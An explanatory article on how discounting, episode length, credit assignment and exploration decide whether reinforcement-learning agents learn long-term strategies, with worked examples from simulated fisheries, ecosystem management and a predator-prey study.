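# Reinforcement learning of strategies that pay off over many seasons

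## How discounting and episode length decide which delayed rewards count

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Researchers call the program the agent and everything it acts on, such as a board game, a power grid or a simulated fishery, its environment. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. The goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, which can mean accepting a loss now for larger gains later.

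Environments with seasons are full of such trades. A fishing fleet that leaves part of the stock in the water catches less this year and more in later years, because a renewable stock regrows at a rate that depends on how much of it is left. Sowing costs grain in spring and returns it at harvest. Crop rotation may cost a year's income and repay it through better soil over several years. Whether training produces behaviour like this depends on three questions:

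- Does the objective favour the long strategy at all, so that an agent with perfect knowledge would adopt it?
- Can the learning algorithm trace a late reward back to the early action that caused it, a task known as credit assignment?
- Does exploration, the trying of actions whose worth the agent does not yet know, ever hit on the strategy?

An agent that fails on any of these eats its seed corn instead of sowing it, but the remedy depends on which failure is responsible. If the objective makes sowing a loss, more exploration won't help. An agent that has never sown has to try it before a better objective can make any difference.

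### Steps, episodes and the discounted return

Time in these problems advances in steps, each consisting of one observation and one action. A step can represent a second or a month, depending on the simulation. A seasonal cycle is one full round of the environment's periodic change, such as one summer and one winter. Most training runs also divide time into episodes. An episode ends after a set number of steps or a final event such as the agent's death, and the simulation then resets to a starting state. The reset erases whatever the agent had planted or left unharvested. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, contrasts these episodic tasks with continual tasks, which have no end and in which the agent can maximize the average reward per step instead of the sum of rewards.

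In an episodic task, training usually maximises the discounted return. If the agent receives r₀ now, r₁ one step later and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

up to the last step of the episode. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by it. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. According to the same overview, discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it gives early rewards more weight. The overview also offers a reading that suits the seasons well: discounting by γ amounts to assuming a chance of 1−γ that everything stops at the next step. With 40 steps to the year and γ = 0.99, next year's harvest has the value it would have for a farmer who saw one chance in three that the world would end first.

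As a rule of thumb, rewards stop counting for much after about 1/(1−γ) steps, known as the effective horizon. This is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The cutoff is gradual, and for a steady stream of rewards, more than a third of the total weight still lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 5%, the horizon is about three times as long, or roughly 300 steps at γ = 0.99.

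### A year of forty steps

In an environment whose seasonal cycle lasts 40 steps, a reward one cycle away has a weight of γ⁴⁰, which is 0.015 at γ = 0.9, 0.67 at 0.99 and 0.96 at 0.999. A reward 25 cycles away, or 1,000 steps, has a weight of about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99 and 0.37 at 0.999.

γ = 0.99 may be high enough for a strategy whose reward arrives the next season. If sowing gives a reward of −0.5 and the next harvest gives 1, the harvest is worth 0.67 at the time of sowing, so sowing is worthwhile. At γ = 0.9, sowing is a clear net loss.

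The result is different for a slower investment. Suppose an action reduces reward by 5 now and returns 1 per cycle from the next cycle on, as clearing a field might. The table gives the discounted total of the returns, to compare with the initial loss of 5.

| γ | Effective horizon | 5 cycles left | 6 cycles left | 25 cycles left | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps (¼ cycle) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
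| 0.99 | 100 steps (2½ cycles) | 1.75 | 1.84 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps (25 cycles) | 4.4 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 24.5 |
| 1 | none | 5 | 6 | 25 | unbounded |

When γ is 0.9 or 0.99, the action yields a net loss however long the episode lasts. When γ is 0.999, it is worthwhile only if at least six cycles remain before the reset. Discounting and episode length each limit how far ahead returns count, and the shorter limit decides the outcome. Relaxing the other limit adds little. At γ = 0.99, going from five cycles to an endless episode raises the value of the returns only from 1.75 to 2.0. With five cycles left, going from γ = 0.999 to no discounting raises it from 4.4 to 5, which is just enough to break even. In a ten-cycle episode at γ = 0.999, the best policy therefore invests only during the first four cycles.

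A fixed episode length also limits which rewards count. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the objective excludes rewards after the time limit, unless the algorithm treats the limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of what would have followed. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice. Nearly all systems that train language models by reinforcement learning set γ = 1, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports, so the end of the answer is the only cutoff. The sum of rewards stays finite without discounting because each answer is a finite episode.

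The number of seasonal cycles before the discounted gains from an action exceed its cost is the action's payback time. Write q for the weight of a reward one cycle away. An action that costs c and returns r per cycle has then earned, after n cycles,

r · q(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q),

and the payback time is the smallest n at which this exceeds c. As n grows, the expression approaches a ceiling of r · q/(1 − q). If the ceiling lies below the cost, the action never pays back. In the example this happens at any γ below about 0.9955. Above that value the payback time shortens quickly: 13 cycles at 0.996, nine at 0.997, six at 0.999. Payback time is therefore a property of the environment and the discount factor together. (For a renewable stock, the gain per cycle also depends on how fast the stock regrows, and that growth has to outrun the discount.)

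The best action can change more than once as γ rises. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) compare two cases in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, the agent chooses between an immediate reward of 10 and a reward of 200 four steps later, and the later reward is the better choice when γ is above roughly 0.5. In the second, the agent can take the immediate 10 or follow a path that gives 50 after one step and a penalty of 50 a step later. That path is better only when γ is between about 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range the gain is discounted too heavily, and above it the penalty cancels too much of the gain. Overfishing follows the same pattern, with a large catch soon and an empty sea afterwards.

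All of these figures depend on how much time a step covers. If the agent in the 40-step world could act twice as often, a year would take 80 steps, and γ = 0.99 would give next year's harvest a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.67, even though the farming was the same. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of engine control, avoids this problem by fixing the horizon in physical time and computing γ from the horizon and the step length. For example, a horizon of 100 time units with steps of 10 units gives γ = 0.9.

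### How a late reward reaches an early action

Pushing γ towards 1 and letting episodes run for decades makes the objective favour the slow investment, but it also makes learning harder. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* explains that more actions compete for the credit over a longer horizon, so with a horizon of 1,000 steps, any of the last thousand actions may have caused today's good harvest.

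Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat credit assignment as the problem of learning an action's influence on an outcome from finite experience. The most direct method is to run an episode to its end and credit each action with the discounted rewards that followed it. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy, because the rewards after sowing a crop also depend on the weather and every later decision.

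Most algorithms reduce the noise with a value estimate, a learned prediction of the discounted return from the present situation. They often train it by bootstrapping, which means using the value estimate of a later situation in place of the rewards that would follow it. Suppose the agent sows by accident and harvests 40 steps later. The harvest raises the value estimate of the situation just before it. On the next pass, the estimate one step earlier rises too, because that situation leads to one with a higher estimate. In the simplest version, the increase moves back one step per pass, so it takes about 40 passes to reach the sowing. Neural networks can reduce the number of passes by applying what they learn in one situation to similar ones, but this also spreads errors. The observations also have to show whether the field contains seed, because otherwise sown and unsown fields share one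 estimate.

A high γ slows this process. In the idealised case that Pignatelli and colleagues describe, each full round of updates multiplies the largest error in the value estimates by at most γ. Cutting the error to 1% of its starting size can take 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

Many algorithms mix real rewards with value estimates. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out the usual way of doing so. The advantage of an action is the amount by which it beats the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. To estimate it, the method first computes a surprise at each step t,

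δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V is the value estimate and sₜ the situation at step t. The surprise is positive when the reward plus the prospects afterwards exceed the prospects before. The advantage estimate then adds up the surprises from the action onwards, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, only the first surprise counts and later rewards affect the result only through the value estimate V, so the result has little noise but includes every error in V. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel out, and the real rewards count at their full discounted weight, with all their noise.

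Direct credit therefore fades over about 1/(1−γλ) steps. At γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, a common setting, that is about 20 steps, or half a seasonal cycle in the example. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the effective horizon ten times as long but extends direct credit only from about 17 steps to 20. The remaining credit for distant rewards has to pass through the value estimate.

In the slow investment, suppose the value estimate is zero everywhere early in training, so that the surprises equal the rewards. The action contributes −5, and all the returns together contribute 0.14, of which 0.12 comes from the first return, 40 steps later. The true discounted worth of the returns is 24.5, so the algorithm will make the action rarer even though the objective strongly favours it. Once the value estimate reflects the worth of a cleared field, the first surprise alone is about −5 + 24.5 = 19.5, and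 the algorithm makes the action more common.

In the experiments of Schulman and colleagues, intermediate values of λ worked best. For a simulated two-legged walker, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the effective horizon was one or two seconds. That is probably long enough to connect a misstep with a fall, but sowing and harvest are further apart. Schulman and colleagues also use γ only to reduce noise, in a task whose real aim is the undiscounted total, whereas elsewhere γ is part of the aim. Designers may therefore choose a low γ because they value early rewards more or because it helps the algorithm learn, and either way it pushes the agent towards short-sighted behaviour. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) says that lowering γ to help the algorithm is not an option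 in long tasks with sparse rewards, while raising it lets errors build up in the value estimates.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tested this trade-off by varying γ from 0.9 to 1. The agents adjusted a setting of a search program while it ran, aiming to finish with as little computation as possible. A good episode took about 67 steps on problems of size 50 and about 150 on problems of size 100, so the 100-step horizon of γ = 0.99 was long enough for the smaller problems but too short for the larger ones. One agent used DDQN, an algorithm that learns a value for every action and picks the action with the highest value. With the original reward, removing the discount cut this agent's normalised running time from 6.4 to 5.5 at size 100, close to the optimum of 5.3, and from 8.6 to 6.0 at size 300. However, learning became less stable, and γ = 0.99 still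 worked better when the experimenters shifted the reward to encourage exploration.

The other agent used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited updates. With the original reward at size 100, its result barely changed, from 6.67 to 6.64. Rescaling the reward let it benefit somewhat from a higher γ on the smaller problems, but not at size 300. The study attributes much of the problem to noise. The variance of the returns stayed near 20 at γ = 0.99, but without discounting it grew steeply with episode length. Both agents had an objective that covered the whole episode, but only DDQN could make good use of it. PPO's settings and weak exploration may also have contributed to its poor results, although an automated search for better settings did not fix them.

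A foraging test by Samiei and colleagues also suggests that the γ that matches the goal is not necessarily the one with which a given algorithm learns best. Their agent collected 40 items from a grid, and the score counted every item in full, which corresponds to γ = 1. The best results came from γ = 0.938 when the items were close together and γ = 0.969 when they were scattered, which give horizons of only 16 and 32 steps.

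### Whether exploration finds the strategy

Credit assignment can only work on events that have happened. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the agent must pick up a key to open a door later and reach the reward behind it. The agent first has to succeed through exploration, largely by chance. Credit assignment then has to connect the reward with picking up the key.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) tests credit assignment and exploration separately. In one credit assignment test, only the first decision matters, and a long chain of irrelevant events follows it. An exploration test called "deep sea" starts the agent in the top left corner of a grid with N rows. At each step the agent drops one row and moves either left, with no penalty, or right, with a tiny one. It receives the prize of 1 only if it moves right at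 every step. The penalties discourage the moves that lead to the prize, much as the price of seed discourages farming. An agent acting at random finds the prize with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one episode in a thousand for ten rows and one in a quadrillion for fifty.

The results show that an agent can have one of these abilities without the other. Standard deep Q-learning, which DDQN builds on, did quite well on credit assignment but extremely poorly on exploration. A variant that uses estimates of its own uncertainty to guide exploration did far better on the deep sea test and about the same on most others.

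Some long-term strategies are much harder to discover by chance than others. An agent can spare a fish just by leaving it alone, which happens often under random behaviour. Farming is closer to the Deep Sea task, because the agent must clear, sow, wait and harvest in that order before it gets any reward. Even a few lucky harvests may not be enough, since PPO and other common algorithms often struggle to learn from isolated successes. Pignatelli and colleagues call it a fundamental open question how often successes must occur before a method can learn from them.

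Exploration can also hide the value of a good first step, because that value depends on what the agent does next. Suppose an exploring agent has a 5% chance at each step of eating its own seedlings. Over a 40-step cycle, the seedlings survive to harvest about one time in eight, so a correct estimate of the value of sowing under that policy is about an eighth of what it would be if the agent never ate them.

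## A fishery: when sparing the stock is the best policy

A fishery with a single owner is a good first case because a few lines of algebra give the best policy, so researchers can measure how far a trained agent falls short of it. Each step lasts one year, a full seasonal cycle. The agent observes the size of the stock and takes a catch, which is its reward. The remaining fish then breed before the next step, and no rival boats can take them.

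### Growth against discounting

Suppose first that the fish left in the water multiply by a factor A every year, however many there are. A tonne caught now is worth 1. A tonne left in the water becomes A tonnes next year, worth γA today. The agent should therefore catch everything now if γA is below 1 and wait if γA is above 1. The same comparison holds every year, so when γA is above 1, an agent with no end date would never catch anything.

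*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives this result as a special case of a rule that it also applies to ecology and economics. Under the rule, one should wait while the reward's proportional growth is faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates are equal. If proportional growth never slowed, the wait would never end. If a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year, its proportional growth falls as it gets larger. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the best time to collect it is after 20 years.

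The rule is all-or-nothing only when every tonne is worth the same. Tannira and Bettencourt also work through a case with diminishing returns, in which the reward is the logarithm of the catch. The best policy is then to catch a fraction 1−γ of the stock every year, or 5% at γ = 0.95, whatever the value of A. If γA is below 1, the agent still runs the stock down, but gradually.

### How much of the stock to leave

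A real stock grows more slowly as it fills its habitat. The standard description is logistic growth. If the agent leaves S tonnes after fishing, the stock a year later is

S + rS(1 − S/K),

where K is the most that the habitat can support and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is zero at S = 0 and at S = K. It is largest at S = K/2, where it adds rK/4 a year.

Assume that fishing costs nothing and that every tonne is worth the same. The catch in any year is the stock at the start of that year minus what the agent leaves. Write x₀ for the initial stock and Sₜ for the amount left in year t. Grouping the terms of the discounted return by Sₜ gives

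x₀ + Σ γᵗ [γ(Sₜ + rSₜ(1 − Sₜ/K)) − Sₜ].

Each bracket depends on only one year's decision. It compares the value today of next year's stock with the catch that the agent gives up to get it. The bracket is largest when leaving one more tonne brings in exactly as much as it costs:

γ[1 + r(1 − 2S/K)] = 1.

Write ρ = 1/γ − 1 for the yearly growth that a spared tonne needs in order to make up for the discount. The condition becomes r(1 − 2S/K) = ρ, and the best amount to leave is

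S* = (K/2)(1 − ρ/r).

The agent should catch the surplus when the stock is above S* and nothing when it is below. Fisheries scientists call this policy constant escapement because the same number of fish escape the nets every year. For r = 0.5 per year, the formula gives the following values.

| γ | ρ | Stock left | Yearly catch, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49K | almost 100% |
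| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45K | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.39K | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25K | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.07K | 27% |
| 0.667 or less | 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 |

The fraction of yearly catch lost is the square of ρ/r, so as γ falls, the loss stays small over a wide range and then rises steeply. At γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of ten years, the agent gets 95% of the largest sustainable catch, but at γ = 0.7 it gets about a quarter.

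These figures hold only for yearly steps. If the agent set a quota every month, the stock would grow about a twelfth as much per step, and the γ below which extinction is optimal would rise from 0.667 to 0.96. An agent with γ = 0.95 would leave almost half the capacity with yearly quotas but nothing with monthly ones.

Sparing a fish can increase the total catch after a single cycle, because the agent can catch the fish and its offspring the next year. Rebuilding a depleted stock takes longer to increase it. Suppose that r = 0.5, γ = 0.95 and only 0.1K is left. The best policy closes the fishery for five years, catches about 0.06K in the sixth and about 0.12K every year after that. Its cumulative catch takes six cycles to overtake that of taking the remaining 0.1K at once, but its total discounted value is almost 19 times as high. The agent can make the right choice each year without foreseeing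 all of this, as long as its value estimate correctly ranks a larger stock above a smaller one.

### When extinction is the best policy

When γ is at or below 1/(1 + r), even the first few fish multiply too slowly to justify sparing them, so the best policy is to catch them all. For a slow-growing species with r = 0.05, this is true for any γ up to 0.952, so an agent that wipes out the stock at γ = 0.95 has found the best policy.

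The mathematician Colin Clark published this conclusion in two papers in 1973, *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* and *The Economics of Overexploitation*. Until then, economists had mostly blamed overfishing on open access, where nobody has a reason to spare fish that others will take. Clark showed that even a sole owner could profit from extinction, provided that the discount rate is high enough relative to the species' greatest possible growth rate and that catching the last animals is still profitable.

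Researchers later questioned how often these conditions hold. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, in *Economics of Overexploitation Revisited* (2007), noted that fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful. In the fisheries they modelled, the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the largest catch. Swanson, in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (1994), argued that people also decide how much land and protection to give a species, so one that grows too slowly to be a good investment can lose its habitat even if nobody overharvests it.

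Fishing costs matter for the design of simulations. Suppose a tonne sells for p and costs c/x to catch when the stock is x. Fishing stops being profitable at x = c/p, so even an agent with γ = 0 stops fishing at that stock. With costless fishing, as in the formula above, only the discount factor gives the agent a reason to leave any fish.

### The last year of an episode

A fixed final date leads to the same extinction at any γ. In the last year of an episode there is no next year's stock to value, so the bracket in the sum reduces to −S, which is largest at S = 0. The brackets for earlier years stay the same, so the best policy leaves S* every year until the last, when it catches all the fish.

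A short episode therefore does less harm here than with a slow investment such as clearing a field, which loses its remaining value at the reset. Sparing fish is worthwhile even in a two-year episode, because the agent can catch them for reward just before the end. The agent starts this final harvest earlier if the fleet can catch only a limited amount per year.

The agent can time the final grab only if it knows the date, because a policy that observes only the stock must treat a given stock the same way in year 3 and in year 200. Treating the time limit as an interruption removes the reason for the grab, since fish left at the end then keep their value.

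### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

The average-reward objective removes the need to choose γ by maximising long-run reward per step. In the fishery, this means leaving a stock of K/2 and catching rK/4 a year. However, nothing temporary affects an average over an unlimited future, so needlessly closing the fishery for ten years makes no difference to the objective.

Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell, is a stricter standard. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best discounted policy for every γ between some threshold and 1. Every problem with a finite number of situations and actions has such a policy, and the policy also achieves the highest average reward. It doesn't waste ten years, because the lost catches would reduce the discounted total at any γ below 1.

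The threshold depends on the problem. The formula above allows the stock to take any value, so there is no threshold, and S* approaches K/2 as γ rises but never reaches it. If the agent can leave only 0, 0.25K or 0.5K, and r = 0.5, leaving nothing is best up to γ = 0.727, leaving a quarter is best from there to 0.889, and leaving half is best above that, so the threshold is 0.889. Adding 0.45K as an option raises the threshold to 0.976, because the agent must value future harvests more to prefer 0.5K to an option that is almost as good. With the original three options and r = 0.05, the threshold is 0.988. Raising γ beyond the threshold doesn't change the best policy, but it can still slow down learning.

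Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of optimum in four small simulated resources with logistic growth. The stock had six, seven, eight or nine possible levels, and its regrowth varied randomly. At each step, the agent could harvest nothing, 20% less than the largest possible regrowth, or 20% more. The reward was the harvest, or a tenth of it if the stock was at zero before or after the step. There was no final date, and γ was 0.9.

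The learner was an idealised version of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for each action in each situation. The table shows how far the average reward of each of the two optimal policies was above or below the learner's.

| Stock levels | Best policy at γ = 0.9 | Best policy for average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.5% | +25% |
| 7 | +1.3% | +1.3% |
| 8 | 0% | +1.9% |
| 9 | +0.3% | +2.4% |

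With seven levels and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best discounted policy earned as much average reward as the best policy for average reward. With six levels and the same γ, the best policy for average reward earned about 27% more. The resources differed only in size, so γ alone isn't enough to predict whether discounting will reduce average reward. The learner with six levels slightly outperformed the best discounted policy because the table measures average reward, which that policy doesn't maximise.

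Barfuss and Mann also tested learners that could not distinguish some neighbouring stock levels. Most earned less, but a few earned about 1% more, as if they gave future rewards more weight than their discount factor implied.

### What trained agents achieve

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent could find the best harvest policy without knowing how the stock grows. They used TD3, an algorithm suited to actions that can take any value in a range, such as a quota. The simulated stock grew with random variation, and the best policy was to leave 0.5 units unharvested every year. Across 100 simulated runs, the agent's total reward was indistinguishable from that of the best policy.

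However, the agent's policy left slightly more fish than it should have, especially when the stock was large. Large stocks were rare in the simulations, so the agent had little experience of them and mistakes there had little effect on its total reward. The main text of the study gives neither γ nor the episode length for the fishery, so the result shows that TD3 can learn to spare a stock, but not how far-sighted the objective had to be.

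Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) trained PPO on episodes of up to 200 yearly steps in *Pretty Darn Good Control*. They kept the default settings of the software library Ray, where γ is 0.99. In their simplest simulation, a fixed number of predators preyed on one fish species. After about ten minutes of training, PPO had learned a policy close to constant escapement, with no fishing across a wide range of stock sizes below the target.

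At very low stocks, though, the agent fished hard. An episode ended early if the stock fell below 0.05, compared with a range of 0.5 to 1 for an unfished population. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to do this early in training, because intensive fishing brings a higher reward when extinction is about to end the episode anyway. The same logic applies in the last year of a fixed episode. Later in training, the agent rarely saw such low stocks and had little chance to unlearn the habit.

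The simulation also imposed a penalty of 100/t if the stock collapsed in year t. The penalty was 10 in year 10 but only 0.5 in year 200, about as much as the agent might earn by catching all the remaining fish. The agent observed the stock but not the year, so it could not delay overfishing until the end.

The same study simulated three interacting species. When the agent could fish only one of them, PPO did about as well as the best constant escapement policy and the best policy of catching a fixed fraction each year. When it could fish two, PPO did better than both policies. It fished less when the predator that fed on both species became scarce, while the simpler policies did not adjust for the predator. PPO kept its advantage when the growth rate of one species fell by half over the first century.

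Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gave the learners much less experience. Each method had 500 steps in a fishery with r = 0.4, K = 10 and γ = 0.95, and the survey averages the results over 20 random seeds. The stock started at full capacity, and no method could catch more than 1.5 units per step. The profit from a catch h was 2h − 0.1h², so each extra unit caught added less profit. Without random variation, the best long-run stock under the formula for S* is about 4.3, which gives a yearly catch of 0.98, close to the maximum sustainable catch of 1.

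Rawat measured regret, which is how much less profit a method earns than an oracle that knows the growth law and plans with it. The constant catch of 0.5 earns 0.975 a step, which implies that the oracle earned about 935 in total, the figure used in the last column.

| Method | Regret | Share of the oracle's profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate growth, with prices and costs known | 13.7 | 1.5% |
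| Estimate growth, prices and costs | 14.7 | 1.6% |
| Q-learning with a table | 275 | 29% |
| Constant catch of 0.5 | 447 | 48% |
| Genetic algorithm | 706 | 76% |
| Maximise this year's profit | 753 | 81% |

The two best methods had a large advantage because Rawat gave them a logistic growth equation. They only had to estimate the numbers in it before planning with it, and their average estimates of r and K were within 1% of the true values. Q-learning had the same discount factor but no growth equation. Its table had more combinations of stock and catch (630) than the run had steps, so it could not try each one even once. It still lost less than a third of the profit, which suggests that sparing fish is easy to discover.

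The method that maximised each year's profit failed because of its objective. It caught the maximum of 1.5 units every year, which earned more than the oracle at first but wiped out the stock within about 15 steps. After that, it caught the few fish that random variation brought back and earned about a sixth of the oracle's profit. The genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of fixed catches, also scored new candidates by a single year's profit, and the stock collapsed in some of its runs.

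Regret weights all 500 years equally, whereas discounting with γ = 0.95 puts 54% of the total weight on the first 15. The discounted objective therefore penalises the collapse much less than the regret in the table does, although it still favours sparing the stock.

### Waiting many years for the benefit

Sparing fish in these fisheries can bring benefits the next year, but a second experiment by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues involved a much longer wait. An ecosystem provided a benefit every year while its environment slowly deteriorated towards a tipping point, beyond which the ecosystem would collapse. The agent could act to slow or reverse the damage, but doubling its effort quadrupled the cost. The agent was compared with a fixed strategy that did just enough each year to cancel the deterioration.

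The TD3 agent spent much more than the fixed strategy at first and earned less, but had overtaken it by about step 200. The fixed strategy kept the ecosystem close to the tipping point, and random shocks eventually pushed most runs past it. The agent moved the ecosystem to a safer distance and usually rescued the runs that still crossed the tipping point, giving up on only 3 of 100. Nobody has calculated the best policy for this problem, so the agent's policy may still be far from it. A reward 200 steps away has a weight of 0.13 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00004 at γ = 0.95, so an agent with the lower value would have had little reason to invest for benefits that late.

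Waiting to fish can also be worthwhile when only old fish are valued. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, trained PPO to manage simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in 1,000-year episodes. Each year had a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. In one version of the task, only fish older than ten years added to the score, but fishing also killed younger ones.

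The agent learned to stop fishing after a boom and then to fish heavily about 8 to 15 years later, when the large generation had grown up. It scored 127 on average, compared with 96 for the best policy of catching a fixed fraction every year. To do this, it needed to observe the average weight of the fish as well as their total weight. When it observed only the total, it could not always tell many young fish from a few old ones, and it scored 93.

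## A predator that lets its prey reproduce, and other foraging agents

In the fishery, the agent chose a catch and received it immediately. A predator has to chase its prey first, so prey may survive because the predator holds back or because it hunts badly. Ritz, Hohnstein and colleagues (2020) trained such a predator in *Towards Ecosystem Management from Greedy Reinforcement Learning in a Predator-Prey Setting* to study when an agent rewarded only for eating would learn to spare prey and eat their offspring later.

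### One predator and its prey

The predator and its prey move around a walled square 30 units wide, and the predator's top speed is 20% higher than the prey's. Each catch earns a reward of 10, and there are no other rewards or penalties. A prey that survives 100 steps creates a copy of itself if the predator is more than 10 units away. The square holds at most ten prey. These 100 steps are the closest thing to a seasonal cycle here, and an episode lasts 500 steps, or five cycles.

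The episode continues after the predator catches the last prey, so a greedy predator gets no more reward until the reset. Ending the episode at that point would not change its discounted return, because the remaining rewards are all zero. However, the predator would get new prey sooner and would never experience an empty square.

The predator learned with DQN, the standard form of deep Q-learning. It observed the distance and orientation of up to three prey, but not their speed, their age or whether they could reproduce. To give the network some memory, Ritz and colleagues fed it the 1 to 80 most recent observations together, depending on the experiment.

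In earlier trials, the predator had shown foresight only once it could navigate and hunt, so the training had two stages. In the first, the predator started among one to ten prey that could not reproduce. The prey could not move at first, then became faster every 1,000 episodes. In the second stage, the predator started with at most three prey, which could reproduce and move at full speed. It could catch a lone prey before it reproduced, so sparing it was a choice. Teaching hunting first makes sense because a predator gains nothing by sparing prey if it can't catch their offspring.

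Ritz and colleagues compared the trained predator with three hand-written ones in episodes that began with a single prey. The first always chased the nearest prey. The second did so half the time and otherwise acted at random. The third chased prey only if at least two were present. After the first stage, the trained predator did about as well as the one that always chased. After the second, its strongest version caught more prey than any of the three, whether the prey fled separately or in a swarm. Its advantage over the third may have come from also learning where to wait, since prey reproduce only when the predator keeps its distance.

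Two further tests examined what the strongest predator had learned. In the first, it had 1,000 steps to hunt between one and ten prey that could not reproduce. This was enough time to catch them all, but it always left at least one. It gave up a catch by doing so, but it had no way to observe that the last prey would never reproduce. In the second test, a lone prey took up to 500 steps to copy itself instead of 100. The predator delayed its first catch roughly in proportion, so it had not simply learned to wait for a fixed time. Both results fit a rule such as "never hunt the last prey", which an agent can follow without predicting how the population will grow.

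### Restraint or failure to hunt

Ritz and colleagues then varied γ and the number of past observations. They trained 20 predators for each combination and averaged the results of the best ten, so a typical run did worse than the table shows. Each cell gives the average number of catches per episode, followed by the number of times prey reproduced.

| Past observations | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
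|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 / 0.1 | 1.05 / 0.1 | 1.83 / 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.08 / 0.1 | 1.27 / 0.3 | 1.61 / 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.18 / 0.2 | 1.56 / 1.1 | 1.00 / 6.4 |
| 20 | 1.74 / 1.5 | 2.39 / 4.1 | 0.15 / 8.4 |
| 40 | 1.69 / 4.9 | 0.04 / 10.4 | 0.08 / 10.6 |
| 80 | 0.06 / 10.3 | 0.04 / 10.4 | 0.06 / 10.2 |

Each episode started with one prey, so the number left at the end is one plus the births minus the catches. With 20 observations, this gives 0.8 prey at γ = 0.97, 2.7 at 0.99 and 9.2 at 0.999. A large surviving stock does not by itself show restraint. The predators with γ = 0.999 caught about one prey every seven episodes, although the square was nearly full, because even the best ten of 20 training runs had failed to produce competent hunters.

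A surviving stock is therefore evidence of restraint only if the predator also hunts successfully once prey are plentiful. The predators with γ = 0.99 and 20 observations meet this condition, catching more than two prey per episode with some left over. A high catch count alone isn't enough evidence either, because a clumsy predator may accidentally give its prey time to reproduce. When Ritz and colleagues made the greedy hand-written predator act at random 70% of the time, it caught more of the prey that fled separately, although its results varied widely.

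The objective does not explain why training at γ = 0.999 produced some of the worst hunters, since this value of γ favoured restraint most strongly. By the growth-against-discount rule from the fishery, waiting for one prey to become two is worthwhile only if it delays the catch by fewer than about 23 steps at γ = 0.97, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. For example, a predator that could catch the lone prey in 20 steps would delay its first catch by at least 80 steps if it waited for the copy. That delay is too long at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 waiting is worthwhile in any episode that leaves time for the hunt.

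With one or five observations, γ = 0.999 gave the most catches of the three values. But hunting collapsed at shorter histories as γ rose, at 80 observations when γ was 0.97, 40 when it was 0.99 and 20 when it was 0.999. Two difficulties seem to have combined. Longer histories gave a small network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, many more inputs to process, and a high γ generally makes value estimates harder to learn.

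The training schedule may also have contributed. DQN bootstraps from a copy of its network, which Ritz and colleagues refreshed every 10,000 steps, so at most 1,000 times in 20,000 episodes. In the idealised case, 1,000 rounds of updates could leave 37% of the initial error in the value estimates at γ = 0.999 but only 0.004% at γ = 0.99. This can't be the whole explanation, because the predators with short histories learned well enough at γ = 0.999.

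The prey in this experiment followed fixed rules and did not learn. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that learning by predators tends to stabilise simulated ecosystems, while learning by prey often causes oscillations and sometimes collapse.

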